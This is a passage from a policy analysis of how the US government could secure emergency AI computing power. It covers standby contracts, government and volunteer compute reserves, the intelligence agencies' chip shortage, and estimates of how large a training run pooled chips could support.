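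Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling details. Army Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026) reported that the Pentagon did not answer a question about the money. The contracts are not public, so some may contain surge terms. San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies* noted that Amazon and Microsoft had long worked on classified systems, and that it was unclear how much the new deals changed for them.

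A later presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, comes closer to the Action Plan's goal. According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the memorandum gave White House officials 90 days to draw up a plan for adequate access to advanced computing, including new high-security facilities. It also gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. Without a contract signed in advance, those companies may be less willing in an emergency, when their machines are most valuable.

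The May deals are still useful preparation. Getting a model approved and running on a secure network takes time, and the companies are doing that work now. Routine use also reveals problems. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million of its staff used its general AI platform in the first five months, which is the kind of regular work the vaccine plants never had. But the deals don't appear to provide a way to get ten times as many chips next week.

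### Why commercial machines can't simply take secret work

The military runs classified work in data centers that are physically separate from commercial networks, usually on bases, where only US citizens may work. Carroll explains in an April 2026 article in The Hill that security rules require such work to stay in dedicated facilities under government control. Commercial data centers may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical security. In a crisis, a cloud company could offer the Pentagon thousands of spare chips that the Pentagon wasn't allowed to use for classified work.

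Intelligence agencies have already run into this barrier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that they were short of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. They could move some problems to unclassified networks, which use ordinary commercial data centers, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets.

Carroll proposes that, in emergencies defined in advance, the military run classified work on commercial chips and use software to separate it from other customers' work. The software would control who could see the data and make sure nothing sensitive stayed on the machines afterward. Google Cloud already protects sensitive but unclassified government information this way.

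Carroll concedes that software controls are not foolproof but thinks the risk may be worth taking in a fast-moving crisis. The Google example only partly supports this view, because secret data would attract more capable spies. A flaw in the software might also expose every site that used it, while a break-in at one walled-off building exposes only that building. Security officials would have to test and approve the controls before a crisis, since a first review during one could use up most of the time the contract was meant to save. Carroll's recommendations include funding the research needed for software separation, so it is better regarded as a goal for the next few years.

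In the meantime, the government could divide the work as it did with the airlines in 2021, with commercial data centers taking unclassified work and the military's own machines taking the rest. Much of a defensive surge could probably stay unclassified, such as searching the software of hospitals, banks and power companies for flaws. But the government's secure machines are already overloaded, so moving other work off them would free only limited capacity.

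### Terms of an AI standby contract

The table compares the main terms of the airline program with those that an AI contract might contain. The AI column is hypothetical.

| Term | Airlines | AI and cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Transportation Command's head, with the defense secretary's approval | Private written notice from the defense secretary, in three stages |
| Response time | 24–72 hours | 72 hours for unclassified work, two weeks for classified |
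| Quantity | 40% of suitable passenger planes, 15% of cargo planes | 5%, 10% or 20% of a company's newest AI chips, depending on the stage |
| Price | Average cost plus a return, the same in an emergency | A rate fixed each year, the same in drills and emergencies |
| Proof of readiness | Inspections, six-monthly reviews, regular flying | Two drills a year with real work |
| Operators | Four crews per plane, from the airline | Cleared staff for each secure site, from the company |
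| Limits on use | Airline may refuse because of operational risk | A list that both sides agree on before signing |

A private notice would be a better trigger than the declared national emergency that the Action Plan's wording suggests, because a public declaration would alert the rival. The rival might still find out once customers saw their service change. Companies would reasonably want something in return, such as a limit of 90 days a year, so that an emergency right didn't become a permanent claim on their machines.

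The contract should state the quantity as a share of the company's chips, as the airline program does with planes. A fixed number of today's chips would be worth much less in three years, while a share would grow and modernize with the company's fleet. A 10 percent pledge from every American site in 2025 would have covered about 7.5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute. The contract should also specify how the machines connect. Chips scattered among many buildings can run separate copies of a finished model, but training a large model on them is much harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

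A rough calculation suggests that buying the right to take over a data center in commercial use could be much cheaper for the government than paying to keep one idle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance each year that the government will take over a 100-megawatt data center for three months. The company would lose about $600 million in revenue during those months, so its expected loss is $30 million a year, one-eightieth of the $2.4 billion it would forgo if the site stood idle all year. The company would ask for more than its expected loss, because some customers might never come back. Even at ten times that loss, the right would cost an eighth as much as keeping the site idle.

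The airlines' incentive would be weaker for AI and cloud companies. From 1998 to 2002, the airlines together averaged $760 million a year from military charters, which one 100-megawatt data center earns in less than four months. Cloud companies want government customers, but few would disrupt their main business for contracts of that size. The government might do better to offer things these companies have trouble buying, such as faster permits and help with grid connections, in exchange for a pledge.

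Displaced customers are a harder problem, because AI companies are already short of chips and almost any call-up would push someone out. The vaccine plants lost potential tenants who feared being displaced, and a hospital choosing a cloud provider might avoid one that had pledged its machines to the Pentagon. If all the large providers pledged the same share of their machines, customers would have less reason to switch. The contract could also require companies to free up machines from their own experiments first, then from customers who pay less for interruptible service.

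A priority rating, which the vaccine contracts let HHS add on its own authority, would shield the company from lawsuits but leave its customers uncompensated, so the government should also pay for their losses at a rate agreed beforehand. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in AGORA's online policy library, separately calls for markets in which buyers can purchase compute for immediate or future use, as they do with commodities. A market price could help by giving both sides an independent measure of what a displaced customer had lost.

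Drills cost little compared with the rest of a standby contract. At commercial rates, one day on a 100-megawatt site costs about $6.7 million, so two days a year would cost roughly $13 million. Officials should use the time for real work and measure how many hours pass before it starts. HHS had trouble judging its vaccine sites because an idle plant is hard to assess. If a company fails a drill, its payments should stop until it passes. HHS held back about two-thirds of Emergent's monthly fee, but only after learning of the contamination.

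A contract for chips is also of little use without a model to run on them. Cloud companies host the models, but according to the Miami Herald, the Pentagon's agreements with the model makers determine how it can use them. A standby arrangement therefore needs both kinds of company. The model maker would have to install each new model's weights on the secure network soon after release, or the government would start its surge with an old version. The model maker would also need engineers with security clearances on call. Some companies may hesitate to keep their weights on machines they don't control, so the contract should specify who may copy the weights and who pays if they are stolen.

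Finally, both sides have to agree on what the government may do. Airlines in the reserve fleet keep operational control of their planes and may refuse a mission because of operational risk. OpenAI says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that its Pentagon agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If thousands of copies of a model were repairing power grid software during a surge without waiting for human approval, OpenAI and the Pentagon might disagree about whether the repairs counted as high-stakes automated decisions.

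The dispute with Anthropic took months to reach a ruling, which is far too long to wait in a surge. A standby contract could avoid some of this delay by listing in advance the emergency tasks the company accepts and leaving out the others. The Pentagon would then need other suppliers for the excluded tasks. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in May that the Pentagon had sought several providers after one partner wouldn't work on the Pentagon's terms.

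## Government reserves of computing power

A government can sign standby contracts for the use of companies' machines, buy its own machines for more certainty, or, if it has little money, ask owners to volunteer theirs. The United States has some experience with all three. The volunteer approach has the clearest record, because people assembled a reserve of volunteered machines during an emergency and then used it.

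### The volunteers of 2020

In March 2020 the federal government, companies, universities and foreign partners formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers time on some of the world's most powerful computers. The members had a working procedure for taking requests and assigning machines within a week, partly because they borrowed the National Science Foundation's existing system for reviewing research proposals.

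By October 2021 the consortium had 43 members and more than 600 petaflops (600 quadrillion calculations a second) of computing power, according to the reserve blueprint from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. This was a huge amount for science, but a single 100-megawatt AI data center would now have about three times as much. Such a site could hold roughly 50,000 modern chips, each doing about 40 trillion calculations a second at the high precision scientists use.

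The members reviewed over 180 proposals, and more than 100 projects went ahead. Researchers studied the structure of the virus, looked for drugs and planned deliveries of medical supplies. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) also lists simulations of air flow and models of hospital use.

The consortium had no formal agreements among its members, so it accepted only open research that scientists could publish. This excluded much of the work that private companies were doing on treatments. NITRD also concludes that the consortium should have worked with the National Institutes of Health and the Federal Emergency Management Agency from the beginning, which would have helped it do more for patients.

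The computers already had users, so the pandemic projects delayed other science. The people who ran the machines also took on a lot of extra work. NITRD worries that diverting computers and staff in this way could harm the country's long-term competitiveness.

An AI surge would give computer owners less reason to volunteer than they had in 2020, when everyone could see the emergency and a company that lent its computers was not helping a competitor. In a surge, the warning might be ambiguous and secret, and the companies with the most chips would be competing with one another. They might still volunteer for open work, such as finding flaws in widely used free software, but they seem unlikely to hand over the machines their next product depends on.

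### A blueprint and an exercise

NITRD's October 2021 blueprint proposed making the arrangement permanent as a National Strategic Computing Reserve. Like Carroll's later proposal for the military, it took the Civil Reserve Air Fleet as a model. Government laboratories, universities and companies would agree in advance to provide computers, software, data and experts. A program office would write the rules for activating the reserve, and a separate federal body would approve them. The members would practice at least once a year.

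The office would need only about $2 million a year, and the software connecting the members' machines another $2 million. The main expense would be additional computers. NITRD suggests paying agencies to buy about 20 percent more capacity than they need. An agency would use the extra machines for its own work in normal times and, in exchange, promise a much larger share of its whole system in an emergency.

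Under this arrangement, an agency with $1 billion of computers would receive $200 million more and might promise half of the total, or $600 million worth, for emergencies. The government would get three dollars of emergency capacity for each dollar it added. This is an attractive price, but it depends on the agency being able to pause half of its work.

Other parts of the blueprint would work badly for an AI surge. Users would have to explain their plans in a proposal, then publish their results, data and code. That is sensible for vaccines and hurricanes, but a government trying to catch up with a rival would want to keep its methods secret.

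In August 2024 the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center, tested the idea in a tabletop exercise, a discussion built around an imagined crisis. Twenty experts, mostly from government agencies, considered a huge spill of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. For the eruption, they discussed the situation after one week and after six months.

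Cohen and Patel report that the experts identified many possible roles for the reserve without settling on one. They hadn't decided how large a crisis should trigger it, or whether it should support emergency workers directly or only researchers. The main obstacle they found was that agencies lacked the legal authority to reassign their computers in an emergency, and Cohen and Patel recommend fixing this before one happens. Congress usually funds a computer for a particular purpose, so an official who runs a machine for climate research might need new legal authority to lend it to people defending power grids.

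The exercise provided little information about an AI surge. Neither disaster involved a rival, and the organizers left private industry for a later stage, although companies own most of the country's AI chips. Before the exercise, only 6 of the 20 participants returned a questionnaire about what their agencies could offer.

By December 2024 there was a pilot office, but Cohen and Patel wrote that month that the reserve was "not yet an operational entity". More than three years after the blueprint, it had a design and a small staff but no computers the government could call on. OpenAI's two later written proposals for a national supply of compute don't mention the plan, which suggests that the reserve had not become an important institution.

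### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI has called for some kind of government reserve three times in a year, and each version was different. *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025) proposed an "American AI Leadership Reserve," in which the government would sign long-term contracts for compute. The company compared the reserve to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil store, and expected the contracts to reassure investors and speed up the building of power plants. The proposal was mostly about encouraging construction, and it did not explain when the government would draw on the reserve or for what purpose.

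In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that governments build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits. He was trying to calm a controversy that began the day before, when the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the US government could help attract investment by guaranteeing loans for AI infrastructure. She retracted the remark after heavy criticism. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He added that a "strategic national reserve of computing power" made sense because large projects take years to finish.

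The third version was Lehane's letter to congressional leaders on May 26, 2026, four days after news broke of the intelligence agencies' chip shortage. Lehane asked for compute that was "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". He let Congress and the administration decide how to provide it, but wanted something more lasting than a single funding request.

OpenAI has a financial interest in such a reserve. It could sell the models the reserve would run, and long-term government contracts could help pay for data centers that it and its partners want to build. In November 2025 it expected to commit about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure over eight years, against annual revenue of just over $20 billion.

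The proposals may still be right, since government agencies were short of chips and owning machines in advance does save time. But Congress should be wary of letting a company that stands to benefit decide how large the reserve must be or which chips it needs. An independent estimate could start from specific tasks, for example by working out how many copies of a model are needed to check a given amount of software in a month.

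### The intelligence agencies' missing chips

The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because they lacked the hardware to run them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, which reprinted a New York Times report. The agencies run most of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud networks, in data centers with no connection to the public internet. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips need a great deal of power and special liquid cooling, and the agencies had not set aside enough money for suitable buildings.

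Anthropic's Mythos model ran better on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized the NSA to keep using it even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The agencies' old hardware had limited their choice of models and weakened the government's position in its dispute with Anthropic. A reserve of current chips would have given the government more options.

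In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly to pay for infrastructure that could support Grace Blackwell chips. It also moved $800 million from other programs to get some capacity sooner. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, and even with immediate approval, Amazon and the other providers would have needed a long time to build the classified data centers.

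The public record doesn't settle whether Congress ever provided the money. On June 24 the administration asked for $67.1 billion in extra defense funding for fiscal 2026, less than half of it for the Iran war. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) lists $12.1 billion of the request as "Other Classified Programs", with no further explanation. *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, assumes that only about $1 billion of that was for the war and that the rest would go to classified purchases and intelligence work. The $12.1 billion could include money for the chips.

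Hegseth's written statement in July, the Department of War's *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026), includes "advanced computing" in an $11.6 billion item that also covers drones, satellites and cyber defense. That is close to the total of three lines in the June request: $2.4 billion for drones, $4 billion for space-based tracking and networks, and $5.1 billion for cybersecurity and autonomy. The computing probably belongs to the $5.1 billion line, which is too small to cover the whole $9 billion. If the request included all the chips, most of the $9 billion was in the classified line.

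In late July the House narrowly advanced a $95 billion package for the war and other priorities, but Ynet's *House Republicans pass $95 billion Iran war budget package* (2026) described its prospects in the Senate as uncertain. The Senate's version of the regular fiscal 2027 defense budget was still a draft on November 19, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. In the meantime the stopgap law kept most programs at 2026 funding levels, so it was a poor way to pay for a large new purchase.

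Approval may also have been secret. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the details of intelligence spending in a classified annex. The administration disclosed only that it had requested $81.9 billion for the national intelligence program in 2027. A $9 billion purchase would be 11 percent of that request, so it would be hard to hide from Congress in the normal budget, but outsiders might never see it.

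One-time funding is also a bad match for computers, because the government would have to replace them every few years. A compute reserve funded by a single emergency request could be modern in 2027 and obsolete by 2031, with no money to replace it. Senate appropriators have the same concern about weapons. To make funding more predictable, their draft shifts to the annual budget nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time spending, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

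Companies have meanwhile expanded the capacity that agencies can rent. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that in June Amazon offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. The credits make computing cheaper for agencies but don't add capacity, and at commercial rates the full amount would rent one 100-megawatt site for about five months.

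Under a July agreement, the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's AI cloud in data centers approved for highly classified intelligence, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). Keeping the computers in secure buildings for government customers avoids the largest obstacle to using commercial machines. This capacity would work as a reserve only if the contract let officials expand their use quickly or clear out less urgent work.

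### Machines the government already has

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource might be turned into a reserve. The National Science Foundation began it as a pilot in 2024, and it gives academic researchers access to computers, data and models from agencies and companies. In September 2026 the foundation was setting up a center to widen that access (Kelley 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*).

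This program has the kind of application system that let the Covid consortium start within a week, and its users' work can usually wait. In an emergency, it would suit open research, such as testing a suspicious foreign model whose weights are public. But it has far less compute than the large companies, so it could not support a capability surge. It would also be the wrong place for secret work, because it was built for universities, many of whose researchers are foreign citizens without security clearances.

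The Genesis Mission is a better candidate. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, directing the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. The laboratories have staff with security clearances and long experience doing classified work alongside open science. They have also run a commercial frontier model on Venado, the Los Alamos machine that Lehane cites.

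The Department of Energy's computers are becoming large enough to be useful in a surge. In October 2025 the department and Nvidia announced plans for a computer with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, equal to roughly two 100-megawatt commercial sites. If the laboratories could free half of it within a few days, the government would have substantial compute for a deployment surge. That would still be small compared with the companies' fleets, so a capability surge would also have to use commercial machines.

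The Genesis Mission is a science program, and its users expect to run research on its machines. To make it a reserve, officials would need to decide in advance which projects stop first, who may order them to stop, and how to compensate the researchers. They would also need legal authority to lend the machines to other agencies, which the 2024 exercise showed was missing. These steps would cost much less than building new data centers, so they are a sensible place to start.

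### Oil keeps and chips age

OpenAI has twice compared its proposals to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Congress created that reserve in 1975, after an Arab oil embargo, and the government keeps the oil in salt caverns along the Gulf Coast. Lehane concedes that there are differences. They are large enough to change how a computing reserve should work.

The most important difference is that oil doesn't become obsolete in storage. A barrel the government put underground in the 1980s would still be useful today, and might be worth much more than it cost. A chip loses value even if nobody turns it on, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The table shows what would happen to $9 billion of equipment that the government bought once and wrote off evenly over five years. The last column assumes that chips' work per watt keeps growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

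| Years after purchase | Value on the books ($ billion) | Work per watt of the newest chips, compared with the reserve's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 times |
| 1 | 7.2 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 5.4 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 3.6 | 4.1 times |
| 4 | 1.8 | 6.6 times |
| 5 | 0 | 10.5 times |

The equipment loses $1.8 billion in value a year, before the cost of power and staff. Operators replace equipment after three to six years, which would put the loss between $1.5 billion and $3 billion a year. Part of the $9 billion would probably go to buildings and cooling, which last longer, so the loss might be somewhat smaller.

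If the chance of an emergency is 5 percent a year, the government would wait 20 years on average for one and lose $36 billion of equipment in that time. It might accept that price to protect against a catastrophe, but it would want to be sure that the machines would work and that no cheaper arrangement would be enough.

The two reserves also protect against different problems. An oil embargo quickly deprives drivers and factories of fuel they need every day. If China blockaded Taiwan and stopped shipments of chips, the chips already in American data centers would keep running. The country would lose its growth in compute and its replacements for broken parts, which would cause serious but slower harm. For that risk, a modest stock of spare chips and networking equipment would probably be a better investment than a second set of data centers.

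Stored oil is also nearly ready to use, since refineries and pipelines are already in place, but a chip in a warehouse still needs a building, cooling, a network, software and a large supply of electricity. The intelligence agencies ran into this problem with Grace Blackwell chips, which their classified data centers could not have housed even if the chips had arrived. A government reserve would therefore have to include the whole data center, which is why it is so expensive to leave unused.

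Spare computers are like spare oil in one respect. A private company has little reason to keep either for a national emergency, because it would pay the whole cost and receive only a small part of the benefit. If the public wants that protection, the government has to pay for it in some form.

### Idle machines and busy ones

As with a standby contract, the government can avoid most of this cost by keeping its machines in daily use and clearing them in an emergency. Clearing them need not take long, because engineers can save the progress of many AI jobs, stop them, and resume them later, but deciding whose work can wait is harder.

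Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of the ordinary work on the same $9 billion of machines can wait, and that an emergency interrupts it for three months. The interrupted jobs would have used up $270 million of the equipment's value (60 percent of a quarter of $1.8 billion). If the chance of an emergency is 5 percent a year, the expected cost is about $14 million a year. The work might be worth ten times the hardware it uses, but the expected cost would then be $135 million a year, less than a tenth of the $1.8 billion that idle machines would lose in value each year.

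Machines in regular use would provide less capacity in an emergency than an idle reserve of the same size, because 40 percent of their capacity would still be in use. The government would need $15 billion of these machines to match the idle reserve. This larger purchase is much easier to justify, though, because the machines would be doing $15 billion worth of computing for agencies that need it.

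Machines in regular use are also more likely to work when needed. An idle data center could fail as the Baltimore vaccine plant did, because faulty chips and outdated software often go unnoticed until someone runs a large job.

The arrangement fails if the ordinary users need more compute in the same emergency. An intelligence agency that noticed a Chinese surge would want its own machines to analyze it, so perhaps only 10 percent of the machines' usual work could wait, instead of 60 percent. Machines used for climate models or materials research would be a much better reserve. The Covid consortium confirms this, because most of its capacity came from scientific computing and the main drawback was delay to other projects. A government that wants a reserve for intelligence work should therefore let its scientists use the machines in ordinary times and house them in buildings secure enough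 for both groups.

The table compares the three designs, assuming that the government sets up the owned and contracted machines before an emergency.

| | Government-owned machines | Capacity contracted in advance | Volunteer consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Venado | CoreWeave and Leidos's classified cloud | Covid consortium |
| Likely time to start | Days, if officials have decided whose work stops | Days to weeks, depending on the contract | About a week to organize, then project by project |
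| Cost before an emergency | High, but offset by daily use | Moderate | A few million dollars a year |
| Secret work | Yes, in secure buildings | Yes, in secure buildings | Mostly no |
| Who bears the loss as chips age | The government | The company, which will charge for it | The members |
| Main danger | Congress doesn't pay for replacements | The company resists when its chips are most valuable | Members don't offer enough |

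A contract can require the company to supply its newest chips each year, so the government wouldn't have to ask Congress to fund replacements. The company would include the chips' expected loss in value in its price, but it can resell older chips to customers who don't need the latest ones, which would be harder for the government. This is a good reason to contract for most of the capacity.

Government-owned machines are better for the small amount of work that can't wait or can't leave government control. They would also let officials begin work during a legal dispute with a company over access to other machines. The owned share could be fairly small if officials needed it only for the first weeks, until contracted machines and commercial ones taken over for the crisis were ready.

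### Holding chips back to slow AI

A government could also use a reserve to prevent sudden jumps in the compute available for AI. It would buy chips to keep companies from using them, then release them gradually, much as some governments have used grain stores to smooth out prices. The aim would be to give society and safety researchers more time to adapt.

The reserve would have to become enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total stock of AI chips doubles each year and the government wants the number in use to grow by only 50 percent a year. The table ignores aging and counts all chips as equal.

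| Year | All chips | Chips in use | Chips in the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 2 | 400 | 225 | 175 |
| 3 | 800 | 338 | 462 |

By the third year the government would hold more chips than everyone else combined. That would cost hundreds of billions of dollars at current spending on AI hardware, and the chips would lose value in storage. The purchases would also keep prices high and encourage manufacturers to build more factories, so the government would have to buy even more. A tax or a legal limit on purchases would slow growth at far lower cost to the budget.

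A pacing reserve would also slow only one source of progress. Researchers would keep finding ways to get more capability from each chip, and companies short of hardware would have a strong reason to look for them. Unless China restrained its own growth, the delay would apply to American companies alone.

The government would still end up with a powerful surge hedge. In the example, releasing all the stored chips in the third year would multiply the compute in use by almost 2.4, provided the government had also paid for the buildings and power to run them. A government that expected to need both to slow AI development and to speed it up might consider this an advantage.

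A rival would probably see a government reserve of chips as a threat. Even if inspectors could confirm that the chips were switched off, China would know that the United States could turn them on within weeks. A reserve meant to slow the race could lead China to build up faster. An agreement in which both countries stored chips under inspection would reduce that danger, but each side would still worry about how quickly the other could take its chips back.

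## Redirecting computing power already in use

A reserve of government machines would probably cover only the first weeks of a surge. Most of the extra compute would have to come from chips already running for someone else, which officials could claim through standby contracts or, failing those, the Defense Production Act. These chips are probably the fastest large source of compute, because the buildings, power and cooling already exist. They suit a deployment surge much better than a capability surge. Engineers could start copies of a finished model on redirected chips within days if they had already adapted it to that type of chip, but a large training run needs its chips close together and takes months to prepare.

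### Who holds the chips

The research group Epoch AI measures AI compute in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A government that reached agreements with those five companies would have covered most of the world's AI compute.

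The companies that develop the best-known models often own none of this hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so an order to free up the machines Anthropic uses might have to go to Amazon. The table gives estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), covering both research and service to customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | Likely range | Main source of chips |
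|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mostly Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's own fleet, mostly its TPU chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented Amazon Trainium, Google TPU and Nvidia chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's own fleet, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's own Nvidia chips |

Together the five developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents, well under half of those running. Cloud customers and smaller AI developers used some of the other 10 million or so, and the rest ran recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram.

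A fairly small pool of chips serves chatbot users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. If Anthropic's chips were split the same way as this spending, the two companies together used about 1.35 million H100-equivalents to serve customers, or 8 percent of the chips then running.

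The training runs that produce released models use less than half of the computing power spent on research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the other uses as experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing ideas, and training models that companies never release.

These figures are nearly a year old, and the industry has grown quickly since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, roughly 40 million H100-equivalents would be running by the end of 2026.

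### How large a training run the chips could support

A simple formula gives the size of a training run:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

The third term is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 35 percent of peak for 90 days:

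100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. It is roughly twice as fast in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, so a company that can train in 8 bits would get more computing from each chip than this figure implies.

The result is about 13 times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and two-thirds of the estimate for Grok 3, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in February 2025. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 operations. A surge could assemble this much hardware without a nationwide effort. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100s, so 40,000 would be enough, and a single 100-megawatt site can hold more than that.

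The table applies the same formula to larger groups of chips.

| Chips used for 90 days | H100-equivalents | Operations | Compared with Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 100,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 0.7 times |
| All of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center | 300,000 | 8.2 × 10^26 | 2 times |
| All of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 4.7 × 10^27 | 12 times |
| The five developers together, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 1.7 × 10^28 | 42 times |
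| A national project, end of 2027 | 27 million | 7.3 × 10^28 | 180 times |

The last three rows are upper limits, since no single run could efficiently use chips scattered over so many sites. The bottom row takes its chip count from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). Berg and Ho estimated that if the US government pooled private compute and spent as large a share of GDP as the Apollo program did at its peak, about $244 billion a year, it could achieve a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 500 times Grok 3. Their figure is higher than the table's because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, 100 days and 40 percent of peak. Such a run would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7.

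Private spending has already overtaken part of this estimate. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone are spending about three times the project's annual budget this year. If 40 million H100-equivalents are running by December and the United States still has three-quarters of them, it would then have 30 million, slightly more than the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected a national project to collect by the end of 2027. However, those chips would be spread across hundreds of buildings and in use for other work.

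Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American compute under one organization, without any new money, would give it four to five times as much as the largest single project has and bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. The 2025 figures are similar, with the five developers together having 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would give the country a project this year about as large as next year's largest would otherwise be. This gain comes only once, and growth after that depends on new chips and power.

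### What slows a training run

The chips in a training run must stay synchronized. Each one processes its share of the data, then they all combine their results and adjust the model before the next step begins, so one slow connection delays them all. Spreading a run over distant sites is possible but inefficient, and the losses grow with the size of the run. Companies can reduce these losses with better network layouts, faster links or by letting the chips process more data between exchanges, according to The Decoder's account of a 2024 Epoch AI study. These changes take engineering time, and the last one can make training less efficient.

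Data centers built for inference often have weaker networks than training sites, because a small group of chips can answer each request by itself. Converting one for training would mean installing new switches and cables in a working building. It would be quicker to move existing work off a site designed for training, and some of these sites are large enough for a surge. Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

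That campus's 470,000 H100-equivalents are about 700,000 Amazon Trainium2 chips, each less powerful than an H100. A company whose software runs on Nvidia hardware couldn't use them without first adapting that software. Anthropic can use chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD because it built software that assigns work among them, which took "years of significant investment", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips and Google mostly its own. A joint project among all three would have to choose one company's software and leave out much of the others' hardware, or spend months rewriting code. Adding up the companies' H100-equivalents therefore overstates the computing power any one team could use.

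Moving the data should be a smaller problem, at least for text. Copying 100 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take a little over two hours. Video takes far more space. A company might also need longer to decide whether to let its training data into a competitor's building than to copy it.

Preparation is probably the longest delay. Before a very large run, engineers train a series of smaller models to learn which settings work and what goes wrong as the scale increases. Berg and Ho call this a serial bottleneck, because each test needs the results of the one before, so adding chips doesn't shorten it much. They suggest that it partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than the company expected. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumed that the run itself would take two to nine months. The 6 months allowed for conversion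 in the timing test's starting example would be enough for 3 months of preparation and a 90-day run, but not for a nine-month run.

A government in a hurry would do better to help a company that is already about to start a large training run, by guaranteeing its chips and removing other obstacles. Offering the company ten times as many chips could backfire, because it would have to redo much of its testing at the new scale.

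The chips could also do useful work outside the main training run. Most experiments are smaller than the final run and independent of one another, so engineers can spread them over many sites. Producing synthetic training data is ordinary inference, so any data center that can host the model can do it. If most research compute goes to work like this, scattered chips would help a capability surge more than one would expect from the limits on a single run.

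### How quickly a site can change hands

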